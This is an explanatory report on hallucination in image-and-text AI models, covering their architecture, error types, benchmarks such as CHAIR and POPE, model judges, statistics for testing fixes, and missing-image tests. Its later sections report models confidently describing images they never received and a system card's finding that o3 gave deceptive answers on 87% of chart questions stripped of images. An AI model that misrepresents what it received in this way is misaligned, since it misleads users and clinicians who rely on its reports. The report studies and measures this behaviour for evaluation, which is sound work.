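# Reducing hallucination and unreliability in AI models that take images and text

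## What image-and-text models are and how they go wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scanned documents, and draft reports on medical images. Their output reads well but is often partly wrong. A model may describe things the image does not show, answer questions about an image it never received, or change its answer when somebody rewords the question.

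*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) traces VLMs back to captioning systems that joined one network for images to another for text. Researchers trained each system for a single task on a fairly small dataset. They now build models on a large language model that can already write, and train them on millions or billions of image-text pairs, mostly from the web.

Attempts to reduce the errors change how the model is trained or how it generates text, or they check its output automatically. These model-level interventions are distinct from changes in how people supervise the output. Each acts at a particular step between the image input and the finished answer.

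### From pixels to words

Most current image-and-text models have three components: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Together they process an input such as a photograph, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, of a dog with a blue collar lying on grass in front of a bench.

The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches. The encoders in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) use patches 16 pixels on a side, which would divide a 640 × 480 pixel picture into 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through layers in which each vector takes in information from the others. The vector for a patch of fur then also contains some information about the animal around it.

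The connector is a small network that converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family, the connector merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder output into one visual token (Qwen, 2025), which would turn 1,200 vectors into 300. The language model then receives the 300 visual tokens and the words of the prompt as one sequence. In an earlier Qwen model, the image vectors sit in the context like the embedding, or word vector, of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

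Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole design as one formula:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x))\,;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *q* the question and *a* the answer. *E* is the encoder, *P* the connector, *f* the language model, and emb(*q*) the word vectors of the question; the semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. The language model cannot recover image information that the encoder and connector dropped. When the image part is empty, *f* still gives every possible answer a probability, based on *q* alone. The model's language prior is the set of probabilities it gives to answers based only on text patterns. Grounding is how much the answer depends on what the image shows.

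The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary (262,000 entries in Gemma 4) a raw score, the logit *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Suppose the caption so far reads "A dog on the grass with a", and only three continuations matter: "collar" with a logit of 3, "ball" with 2 and "leash" with 1. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "collar". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would write "ball" about one time in four, although the photograph has no ball. If the language prior had raised the logit of "ball" above that of "collar", greedy decoding would write "ball" every time. The chosen token then joins the input for the next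 step, so after writing "ball" the model may well go on to give it a colour.

Lee and colleagues traced a real photograph of a dog on grass through a model of this kind. They had trained only the connector, which has 50 million parameters and joins a fixed encoder to a fixed language model with 743 billion. The logit lens, a probe that decodes each layer's values as if that layer were the last, began to decode the dog's patches as "dog" only in the middle layers. A second probe, which accounts for what the remaining layers will do to those values, decoded the same patches as "dog" from layer 12 of 78. A simple classifier on the connector's output already separated object from background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this model, then, the concept is already present in the visual tokens when they enter the language model.

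A model may receive visual information but not use it in its answer. On a task about how reflective surfaces are, the same model scored 14.1 points lower with the image than without it. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the language prior overriding visual information that the model had received, though misleading visual tokens could produce the same drop.

A chest X-ray goes through the same steps. Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes an open medical model that resizes each image to 896 × 896 pixels. Its encoder turns the image into 256 visual tokens, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), so each token covers, on average, a square of 56 × 56 pixels. A hairline fracture may cross only a few of these squares. The developers tuned the encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them with microscope images of tissue,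 and the training data also included 231,483 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The same groups' *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer version that also compares X-rays taken at different times.

Some models keep the visual tokens out of the text sequence. In cross-attention designs, which the early model Flamingo made popular, separate layers let each text token draw on the image vectors, which stay unchanged as the text passes through the network. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) found that this design roughly halved the memory needed for training. Published cross-attention models do worse at reading charts and documents, but under identical training the gap shrank to a few percent on most benchmarks.

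Other variants change the encoder or the point where image features enter the language model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and feeds in patches of 48 × 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication. Qwen3-VL also adds image features at the first three layers of the language model, and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways to build such extra entry points. A method that edits a model's internal values therefore has to fit that model's layout.

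### The kinds of error

From here on, "hallucination" means a statement about a supplied image that the image does not support. The table gives made-up examples of the main kinds of error, using the dog photograph and an X-ray that shows a little fluid beside the right lung and no tubes.

| Error | Dog photograph | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | "A ball lies beside the dog." | "A breathing tube is in place." |
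| Wrong attribute | "The collar is red." | "There is a large amount of fluid." |
| Wrong relation | "The dog is lying on the bench." | "The fluid lies beside the left lung." |
| Mirage | The upload fails; the model describes a dog in a garden. | The upload fails; the model reports an enlarged heart. |
| Inconsistent answers | The caption mentions a ball; asked whether there is one, the model answers no. | The model answers yes to "Is there fluid?" and yes to "Is the film normal?" |
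| Misplaced confidence | "The collar is definitely red." | "Large amount of fluid. Confidence: 100%." |

In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), a report generated by the model Lingshu described a breathing tube that the patient did not have. *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (2025) found that reports from two other models often referred to earlier X-rays that did not exist. The reports also gave distances in centimetres with no scale to measure against. These errors seem to be patterns learned from radiologists' reports, which do compare X-rays and give distances, so the sentences sound right.

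Researchers agree on broadly dividing hallucinations into object, attribute and relation errors, but they agree much less on which errors belong to each type. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) and *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) both count a wrong number of objects as an attribute error, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) groups it with basic object errors. *HalLoc* (2025) treats "door to the left of the image" as an attribute and "mirror above the sink" as a relation, and adds a fourth type for a wrong description of the whole scene. These differences make error rates by type hard to compare across papers.

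*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) counts a missed finding on a chest X-ray as one of eight types of hallucination, alongside others such as invented findings, wrong locations, wrong severity and self-contradiction. Under the definition above, an omission is a different failure, because the model made no statement that the image could contradict. Omissions need separate treatment because a model that mentions less will invent less but may miss more.

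*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image that nobody supplied. The paper distinguishes mirages from hallucinations because the whole premise is false, not just a detail. A failed upload is enough to cause one. From here on, this report also uses the term for a case outside the paper's definition, in which someone attaches the wrong picture and the model answers as if it had received the one the question is about.

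Inconsistency is a useful warning because people can spot it without knowing the right answer. If a model gives two contradictory answers about one image, at least one must be wrong. Agreement proves less, because a model can give the same wrong answer however the question is worded, such as reporting a ball that isn't in the image.

Confidence can mean two things. One is what the model states in words. Wang and Li asked for a percentage with every answer, and Qwen2-VL, an older open model, gave 100% in 89% of its responses; 73.6% of those responses contained at least one error. (That count includes omissions, and the reference labels came from software that read radiologists' reports.) The other meaning is the spread of the token probabilities, which researchers often summarise as entropy:

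$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is about 0.83 for "collar", "ball" and "leash" above, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.10. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) treats high entropy as a sign that the model may be making something up. This sign is rough because a harmless choice between "grass" and "lawn" also raises entropy.

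### Faithful to the image, or true of the world

An answer can match the image and still be false. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives a text example, in which a passage names the previous holder of an office. Similarly, a photograph might show an office door whose nameplate still has the name of a director who left last year. If a model is asked who the director is and reads out the nameplate, its answer matches the image but is false. If it gives the new director's name, the answer is true, but nothing in the image supports it. If the question is whose name is on the door, the correct answer is the old name.

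A description of an X-ray can also be true of the patient without being supported by the image. If a patient has early pneumonia that the X-ray does not show, "pneumonia" is true of the patient but a hallucination as a description of the X-ray. "No pneumonia visible" is faithful to the X-ray, but "no pneumonia" is false. Huang notes that people who label images may also distinguish "absent" from "not visible", a difference that a yes/no question about an object hides.

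Better grounding, which makes a model rely more on the image, helps when the image holds the answer. But if the image shows an outdated nameplate, it makes the model more likely to name the wrong director. Suppressing the language prior can also hurt, because the prior may supply a sensible inference when a picture is blurred or partly hidden.

### Where a developer can intervene

| Point | What the developer changes | Access needed |
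|---|---|---|
| Training data | The images, questions and answers the model learns from | Weights, and the computing power to train |
| Training objective | What training rewards or penalises | Weights, and the computing power to train |
| Decoding | How the next token is chosen | Logits at every step |
| Internal values | Vectors or attention inside the running model | A copy of the model whose internals the developer can edit |
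| Finished draft | Individual claims in the text | Text interface |
| Decision to answer | Whether to send, withhold or refer the answer | Text interface; token probabilities can help |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can work at every point in the table. A hospital that rents a closed model through a text interface can work only at the points in the last two rows, though it can also try changing the prompt or supplying extra evidence.

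Huang grades methods by the preparation they need, separately from the access they need. Some methods work with existing components, some need example data to set a threshold or a direction, some need an extra trained component, and some retrain the model itself. The label "training-free" can mislead a buyer, because a method that needs no retraining may still need access the buyer doesn't have. For example, Sanogo and Ardiccioni correct drafts without retraining, by cropping neglected parts of the image and asking the model about them again, but their method uses attention weights and token probabilities that a plain text interface does not provide.

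### The person who checks

Human oversight here means review by a person who can correct, reject or overrule the output before it takes effect, not just read it afterwards.

The reviewer also needs the image. "Small amount of fluid beside the left lung" would be accurate for many X-rays, but it is wrong for the one in the table. A reviewer with only the text can catch a contradiction or an anatomical impossibility, but needs the X-ray to check which side the fluid is on. Asking the model to explain its answer does not replace the image. Asadi and colleagues found that a model's descriptions of images it never received, and its written reasoning about them, look the same as those for real images when read on their own.

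Experiments are needed to measure how well reviewers do when they have the image. Even a reviewer with the right X-ray may not catch a mirage. If the upload failed and the model's guess happens to match the X-ray, the reviewer will find nothing to correct. Only a record of what the model received would show that the report was a guess.

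## Measuring how often a model invents what it describes

How often a model invents things depends partly on the task, because it chooses which objects to mention in a caption but must answer yes/no questions about objects the tester picked. Researchers still rely heavily on one test of each kind, CHAIR for captions and POPE for yes/no questions. Both check only whether an object is in the image, so they do not count a wrong colour or position as an error.

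### CHAIR: invented objects in captions

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects a caption names with a list of the objects in the image. It gives one rate per object and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

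The list usually comes from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people labelled 80 classes of object. A program picks out the object words in each caption, converts synonyms such as "puppy" to the class name, and counts any class missing from the image's list as invented. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used CHAIR's code this way to separate real from invented objects in descriptions of 1,000 COCO images by LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model.

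COCO has classes for dogs, benches and sports balls but none for collars or leashes. If a model captioned the dog photograph, CHAIR would count an invented ball as an error but miss an invented leash.

CHAIR also improves when a model simply says less. In this made-up example, a developer changes a model and runs it again on the same 100 images:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named | 700 | 400 |
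| Invented objects | 84 | 24 |
| Share invented (CHAIR per object) | 12% | 6% |
| Correctly named objects | 616 | 376 |

The error rate has halved, but the captions also name 240 fewer correct objects, a drop of 39%. It is unclear whether the model now recognizes objects more accurately. It may name the obvious objects first and make more errors toward the end of a long caption. If so, cutting the old captions short would have had the same effect. The developer can check this by counting errors among the first four objects in each old caption. If about 6% of those were already wrong, the change has only made the captions shorter.

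Huang concludes from published comparisons that informativeness and faithfulness to a source need to be measured separately. For captions, that means reporting the number of correctly named objects as well as the CHAIR score.

### POPE: yes/no questions about objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the effect of caption length because every model answers the same questions, all of the form "Is there a dog in the image?"

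Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, describe the most common version. It has 500 COCO images, each with at least three labelled objects, and six questions per image. Three questions name objects that are present, and three name objects that are absent. There are three ways to choose the absent objects:

- **Random:** any of the COCO classes that the image's labels do not include.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that appear most often in the whole image set.
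- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in this image, such as a fork when the picture shows a knife.

Each way gives a set of 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes". The "yes" questions are the same in all three sets.

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, but it hides which mistakes the model makes. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of objects really present to which it says "yes". With *TP* for correct "yes" answers, *FP* for wrong "yes" answers and *FN* for wrong "no" answers:

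$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that answers "yes" to every question gets 50% accuracy and 100% recall, so its F1 is still 67%. This bias shows up in the share of "yes" answers, which should be near 50%.

Two versions of the open model InternVL2.5 show why this matters. The figures are averages over the three sets, from Neuhaus and Hein's results:

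| | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Precision | 83.0% | 93.3% |
| Recall | 95.9% | 81.5% |
| Share of "yes" answers | 58.3% | 43.7% |
| Wrong "yes" answers, of 1,500 | 311 | 90 |
| Wrong "no" answers, of 1,500 | 61 | 278 |

The 26B-MPO and 38B versions are equally accurate, but the 26B-MPO version reports absent objects more than three times as often, while the 38B version misses more than four times as many objects that are present. A fix can also raise a cautious model's accuracy just by making it answer "yes" more often, which accounts for some reported gains from changes to decoding.

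The choice of absent objects also affects the number of wrong answers. The 26B-MPO version gave 107 wrong "yes" answers in the random set, 319 in the popular set and 506 in the adversarial set. This rise would be expected if the model's language prior fills in objects that usually go together. Part of it may come from missing labels, because an object that usually appears in such scenes is also more likely to be present but unlabeled.

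### Wrong labels and narrow object lists

Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 POPE images and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. Among the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among those originally labelled "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. COCO's labels listed a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley on a plate as broccoli, and omitted people in the background and chairs behind a tennis player. The ambiguous cases included a teddy bear labelled "bear".

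Correcting the labels separates the two InternVL2.5 models, with the 38B version rising to 93.2% accuracy and the 26B-MPO version reaching only 88.2%. The original labels had marked the 38B model wrong for correctly answering that objects were absent, and the 26B-MPO model right for answering that absent objects were present. Several models also moved far in the rankings by average F1. Of the 17 models tested, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

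As models improve, label errors make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for deciding where in an image a model should look, checked 234 POPE answers that the original labels marked wrong, all given from a single view of the image. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and only 56, about a quarter, were clear errors. A fix that changes a POPE score by one or two points may therefore be fitting the label errors.

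Better labels do not make the test much harder. Many models already get more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right, and the questions still cover only 80 kinds of object. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, argue that small, curated image sets underestimate how often models report absent objects. They search a web-scale collection for images that reliably cause the error:

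1. For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In a stronger version, an image generator turns these into 50 pictures and adjusts each until the VLM reports the object and a separate object detector does not.
2. The program retrieves 20 real images for each description or picture. It keeps those in which the VLM still says "yes" and the detector finds nothing.
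3. For every image kept, it retrieves 50 similar ones to see whether the error recurs.
4. It groups the images that fool the model into clusters.

In the stronger version, the generator minimises the sum of two penalties:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{"yes"}) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object})\big)$$

The penalty is small only when the VLM is likely to answer "yes" and the detector is confident that the object is absent. Without the detector term, the generator could keep the penalty small by drawing the object.

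For three VLMs and 380 object classes, the search found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. Some of the associations are easy to guess. For example, PaliGemma, one of the three models, reported a cello when the image showed sheet music. Others are odd, such as a leopard reported in pictures of beads. The images also caused similar errors in seven other models that were not used in the search.

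These counts are not error rates, because the search looks only for failures. It also relies on a detector to check that the object is absent, and the detector can be wrong. Augustin and colleagues set it to report an object even on weak evidence, which reduces the risk of calling a correct "yes" a hallucination. The DASH images are useful as a second test of whether a fix that works on COCO photographs also works on images known to cause hallucinations.

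Two other common benchmarks test more than whether an object is present. AMBER uses both captions and yes/no questions, covers attributes and relations as well as objects, and scores by fixed rules, so it needs no model as judge. Augustin and colleagues note that scores on its object questions have already reached their ceiling. HallusionBench pairs related questions, such as the same question about a chart and about an edited copy of it. A model that repeats what it remembers about the chart will get at least one of the two wrong. A good score on a visual benchmark still does not prove that a model used the image, because models can answer some of the questions without it.

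### Models as judges

Fixed rules can score "yes" or "no" answers but not a paragraph about an X-ray. People can check such a paragraph claim by claim, but this is slow, so developers often have another model do it. That model also makes mistakes, and developers need to know how many before using its scores.

Researchers often report agreement between a judge and people as kappa, which corrects for chance:

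$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* compares four automatic scores with human labels. A GPT model's grade of how severe the hallucination was matched the labels most closely, with a kappa of 0.55. A more detailed procedure, in which GPT judges split each answer into claims and rated every claim, matched them less well, with a kappa of 0.29.

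The score behind that paper's main results had a kappa of 0.48. It flagged 90.5% of the answers that people had marked as hallucinated, but its F1 of 0.683 implies a precision of about 55%, meaning that people had accepted nearly half of the answers it flagged. According to the paper, the score also tends to penalise long answers, so a fix that shortens them could look better than it is.

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, tested Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, as a judge of answers from five VLMs in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three people marked the errors in each answer. The judge received the image, the question, the answer and nearly the same instructions as the people, and chose among six labels: invention, wrong description, misread text, wrong count, other error, or none. Its label counted as right if at least one of the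 three people had used it. Under this generous rule, the judge was right between 40% and 68% of the time, depending on the VLM and language.

The judge missed many errors that people found in randomly chosen answers, and it raised many false alarms among the answers it had selected as faulty. People also disagreed, most of all on the random sample. If three careful readers cannot agree on whether "the man looks tired" goes beyond the photograph, their labels cannot be used to check the judge's verdict on that claim.

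A developer who has measured a judge against people can correct for its errors. Suppose it catches a share *s* of real errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of correct answers. If it flags a share *r* of all answers, the true error rate is

$$e = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a judge flags 80% of wrong answers (*s*) and 10% of correct ones (*f*). If a model's true error rate is 10%, the judge will flag 17% of its answers. If a fix halves the true rate to 5%, the judge will flag 13.5%, so the error rate will appear to fall by about a fifth instead of a half. Correcting for the judge's mistakes only works if *s* and *f* stay the same. A fix that changes the style of the answers may change both, so people need to label a sample of answers from before the fix and another from after it.

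### Consistency under rewording

A model can be right about the ball when the question is "Is there a ball?" and wrong when it is "Can you see a ball anywhere?" One way to measure this is to collect *k* answers to the same question and take the share of answer pairs that disagree:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{k(k-1)}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times answer *a* came up. If ten wordings produce seven "no" answers and three "yes" answers, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 47%. The developer then averages this over all questions. Repeated runs with identical wording need their own flip rate, because they measure the effect of sampling and not of the wording. The rewordings must also keep the meaning: the right answer to "Is the ball missing?" is the opposite of the right answer to "Is there a ball?"

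Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, divide confident errors into two kinds. An error is a "semantic illusion" if some equivalent wording, instruction or decoding setting produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods on two language models, the methods that aim to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. If this carries over to VLMs, a fix tested mostly on semantic illusions will look more effective than it is.

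Their labels became fairly stable at about ten rewordings, where agreement with the labels from all 30 reached a kappa of about 0.8. Because the models took only text, ten is a reasonable starting number for image questions but hasn't been established for them. They also found that Llama models gave exactly the same text under different decoding settings only 34% of the time, though the resulting labels agreed 85% of the time. A flip rate for open answers should therefore count changes in meaning rather than changes in wording.

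Since a model can be consistently wrong, a flip rate needs an accuracy figure beside it.

### Testing a fix

The simplest sound test of a fix runs the model on the same items before and after, then counts corrected and newly introduced errors separately. Here are two invented fixes, each tested on 300 questions:

| | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 45 | 45 |
| Errors corrected | 15 | 40 |
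| Errors introduced | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong after | 30 | 30 |

Both fixes lower the error rate from 15% to 10%, so they would look equally good in a paper that reports only the totals. Fix B corrects far more errors, but it also makes the model get 25 answers wrong that it previously got right. In a hospital, those might be the routine X-rays that staff have come to expect the model to read correctly.

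The evidence for the two fixes also differs in strength. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, uses only the items that changed. With *b* errors corrected and *c* introduced, it computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time if the fix had no overall effect. Fix A scores 15. Fix B scores 3.5, so its gain could still be luck.

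If the model samples its answers, some will change between runs even without a fix. Running the unchanged model twice shows how many. If 20 answers go from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong between those two runs, much of Fix B's apparent effect may be the same random variation.

Evaluations should count declined answers separately, because a model can avoid errors by refusing to answer. Reporting both coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) shows this tradeoff.

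Small tests say little about rare errors. If a model makes no errors in 300 independent cases, the highest true rate *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01$$

A simple approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. If the true error rate were 1%, a hospital that processes 10,000 images a month would still get about 100 wrong reports each month.

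The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and benchmark questions often are not. POPE's three sets contain 9,000 questions, but all of them concern the same 500 images, and the "yes" questions repeat across the sets. If an image is hard to read, the model may answer every question about it wrongly. The uncertainty should therefore be estimated by image rather than by question, for instance by repeatedly resampling the images at random, together with all their questions, and recalculating the result.

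### Error rates in 2026

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Each described 100 COCO photographs and 100 film frames with complex social scenes. The four older captioning systems often invented objects, especially in the film frames, where one system described a frisbee that wasn't there. The five newer models, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, very rarely invented objects. Their descriptions were about as close to the best human description as those of the top-ranked human writers.

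The test gave the newer models few chances to invent anything, because they had to write a single sentence and leave out objects that did not help to explain the scene. The researchers also looked for errors only where a newer model's description differed from the human ones. An early Gemini model invented nothing in its descriptions of the 200 images, but its true rate of invention could still be about 1.5%.

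Direct questions give much higher rates. UniHall, the benchmark in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, has 2,170 questions, and its compilers edited some of the images to make them harder. The table shows the share of answers that its main automatic score marked as hallucinated:

| Model | Object present? | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
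| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 26.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% | 28.6% | 30.0% |

All six models did worse on attributes and relations than on object presence, the only thing CHAIR and POPE measure. Newer versions were not consistently better than older ones. When the testers altered the images and prompts to provoke errors, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2% over the whole benchmark, which also includes questions about instructions and general knowledge.

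Small differences in the table mean little. The object column appears to rest on 200 questions per model, so a rate of 14% has a margin of error of about five points either way. That column's score also has a precision of about 55%, so the true rates may well be lower. Laboratories have since replaced most of these models, and the figures do not show how the newer ones would do.

The two studies are compatible. A model that almost never invents an object in a one-sentence caption can still get one in seven difficult questions about objects wrong. For a developer, the more relevant rate is the one measured on the task closest to the intended use. A tool that drafts X-ray reports has to make claims about many specific findings, which is closer to answering UniHall's questions than to writing one-sentence captions.

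*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now make almost no errors about what they can directly observe. That result does not apply to images, because the benchmark gives models only text. Its three kinds of task are set in grid worlds, chess games and computer terminals. In the grid world tasks, for example, the model reads a list of objects or a map made of typed characters.

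HalluWorld uses a program to create each scene, so the scene's exact contents are known without anyone having to label them. An image benchmark could copy this advantage. The program can also present the same scene in different formats. GPT-4o-mini's error rate was 18.8% with lists and 39.5% with typed maps, a difference due to the format rather than the scene's contents.

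## Testing whether the answer comes from the image

If a model wrongly reports a ball in the dog photograph, the cause may be expectations it learned from text, the information the image encoder passed on, how the language model used that information, or the length of the caption. Each cause needs a different kind of fix, so a developer can't tell what to repair from an error count alone.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Results that point to it | Kind of fix |
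|---|---|---|---|
| Language prior | Text patterns outweigh what the image shows | The answer stays the same when the image is removed, swapped or edited | Training on images that contradict expectations; decoding that weakens the prior |
| Weak encoder | The visual tokens lack the detail | Enlarging the region corrects the answer; a probe of the encoder's output fails | Higher resolution, cropping, a better encoder |
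| Loss in the language model | The visual tokens hold the detail, but the answer does not use it | A probe succeeds where the model fails | More training of the connector and language model; edits to internal values |
| Drift | Later words depend less on the image than earlier ones | The image's effect on each word shrinks as the answer grows | Shorter answers; changes to decoding; checks on each claim |

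A strong language prior and a loss of visual information inside the language model are easy to confuse, because the visual tokens are accurate in both cases. The pattern of wrong answers helps to tell them apart. If the prior is the cause, wrong answers should cluster on whatever the text makes likely, such as a ball near a dog. If visual information is being lost, they should be more scattered.

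Anyone with a text interface to the model can test it by removing, swapping, editing or enlarging the image, or by rewording the question, but probing the encoder requires a copy of the model.

### Removing the image

The simplest test sends a question about an image without the image. The right reply is that no image has arrived.

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University wrote 200 such questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, number plates and floor plans. They sent each question with no system prompt and no hint that the image was missing. A few questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, could have passed as general knowledge, so they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some uncertainty.

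The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. Many answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

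The mirage rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The public chat sites produced fewer mirages than the programming interfaces that developers use, which suggests that the sites have extra safeguards. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed that advantage. A hospital's software might well send a line like that automatically, even when the upload has failed.

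The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image (a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart trace, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole), 200 times each. It diagnosed disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, although those two were among the most common individual results. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably raised the number of diagnoses, and the test covered only one model. Even so, a healthy person could be sent for urgent treatment because an image failed to upload.

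These results only show what models do without an image, so they are not evidence that models ignore images they have, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that. They suspect that training is the cause, because it rewards the right next word however the model arrives at it, so a model loses little by ignoring the image when the text is enough.

### Missing-image tests by developers

OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-5 and got a much lower rate. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on its safety tests at release, describes removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

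OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content, such as the image a question was about, from training requests and rewarding the model for responding that it could not do the task. The test therefore resembled the training. The Stanford questions covered far more kinds of images, and some of the Stanford runs used GPT models with reasoning switched off.

The two tests also score replies differently, so the same model can get different rates. OpenAI defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's own reasoning or actions, while under the Stanford rule a reply passes if it mentions the missing image or expresses doubt. Suppose a model replies to 100 questions about missing charts. It points out the missing chart in 40 replies, gives an answer marked "probably" in 20, and gives a plain answer in the other 40. The Stanford rule gives a rate of 40%. A stricter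 rule that accepts only a mention of the missing chart gives 60%. If the model's reasoning noted the missing chart before 10 of the plain answers, a narrow reading of "deception" gives 10%.

System cards from 2026 contain little comparable data. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test with 500 prompts that each lacked something the reply needed: an unfilled template field, a missing attachment, or an earlier conversation that never took place. The card gives no separate result for images. Mythos Preview invented the missing content least often of the Claude models tested. Anthropic had chosen prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to invent things, so that model's rate of invention is inflated. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card, Mythos Preview avoided inventing content on 93.8% of prompts, compared with 80.8%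 for the best earlier model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no missing-image test in its contents. The card's closest measure, which covers misreported files, tool outputs and earlier messages, rose slightly but within the expected noise. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only disallowed requests that combine text and images. Buyers who need a missing-image rate for these models will probably have to measure it themselves, with the interface and prompt they use in daily work.

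### How much of a benchmark score needs no image

Removing the images from a whole benchmark shows how many of its questions a model can answer from text. Asadi and colleagues call the result a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

One test covered four models and six benchmarks, three medical and three general. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

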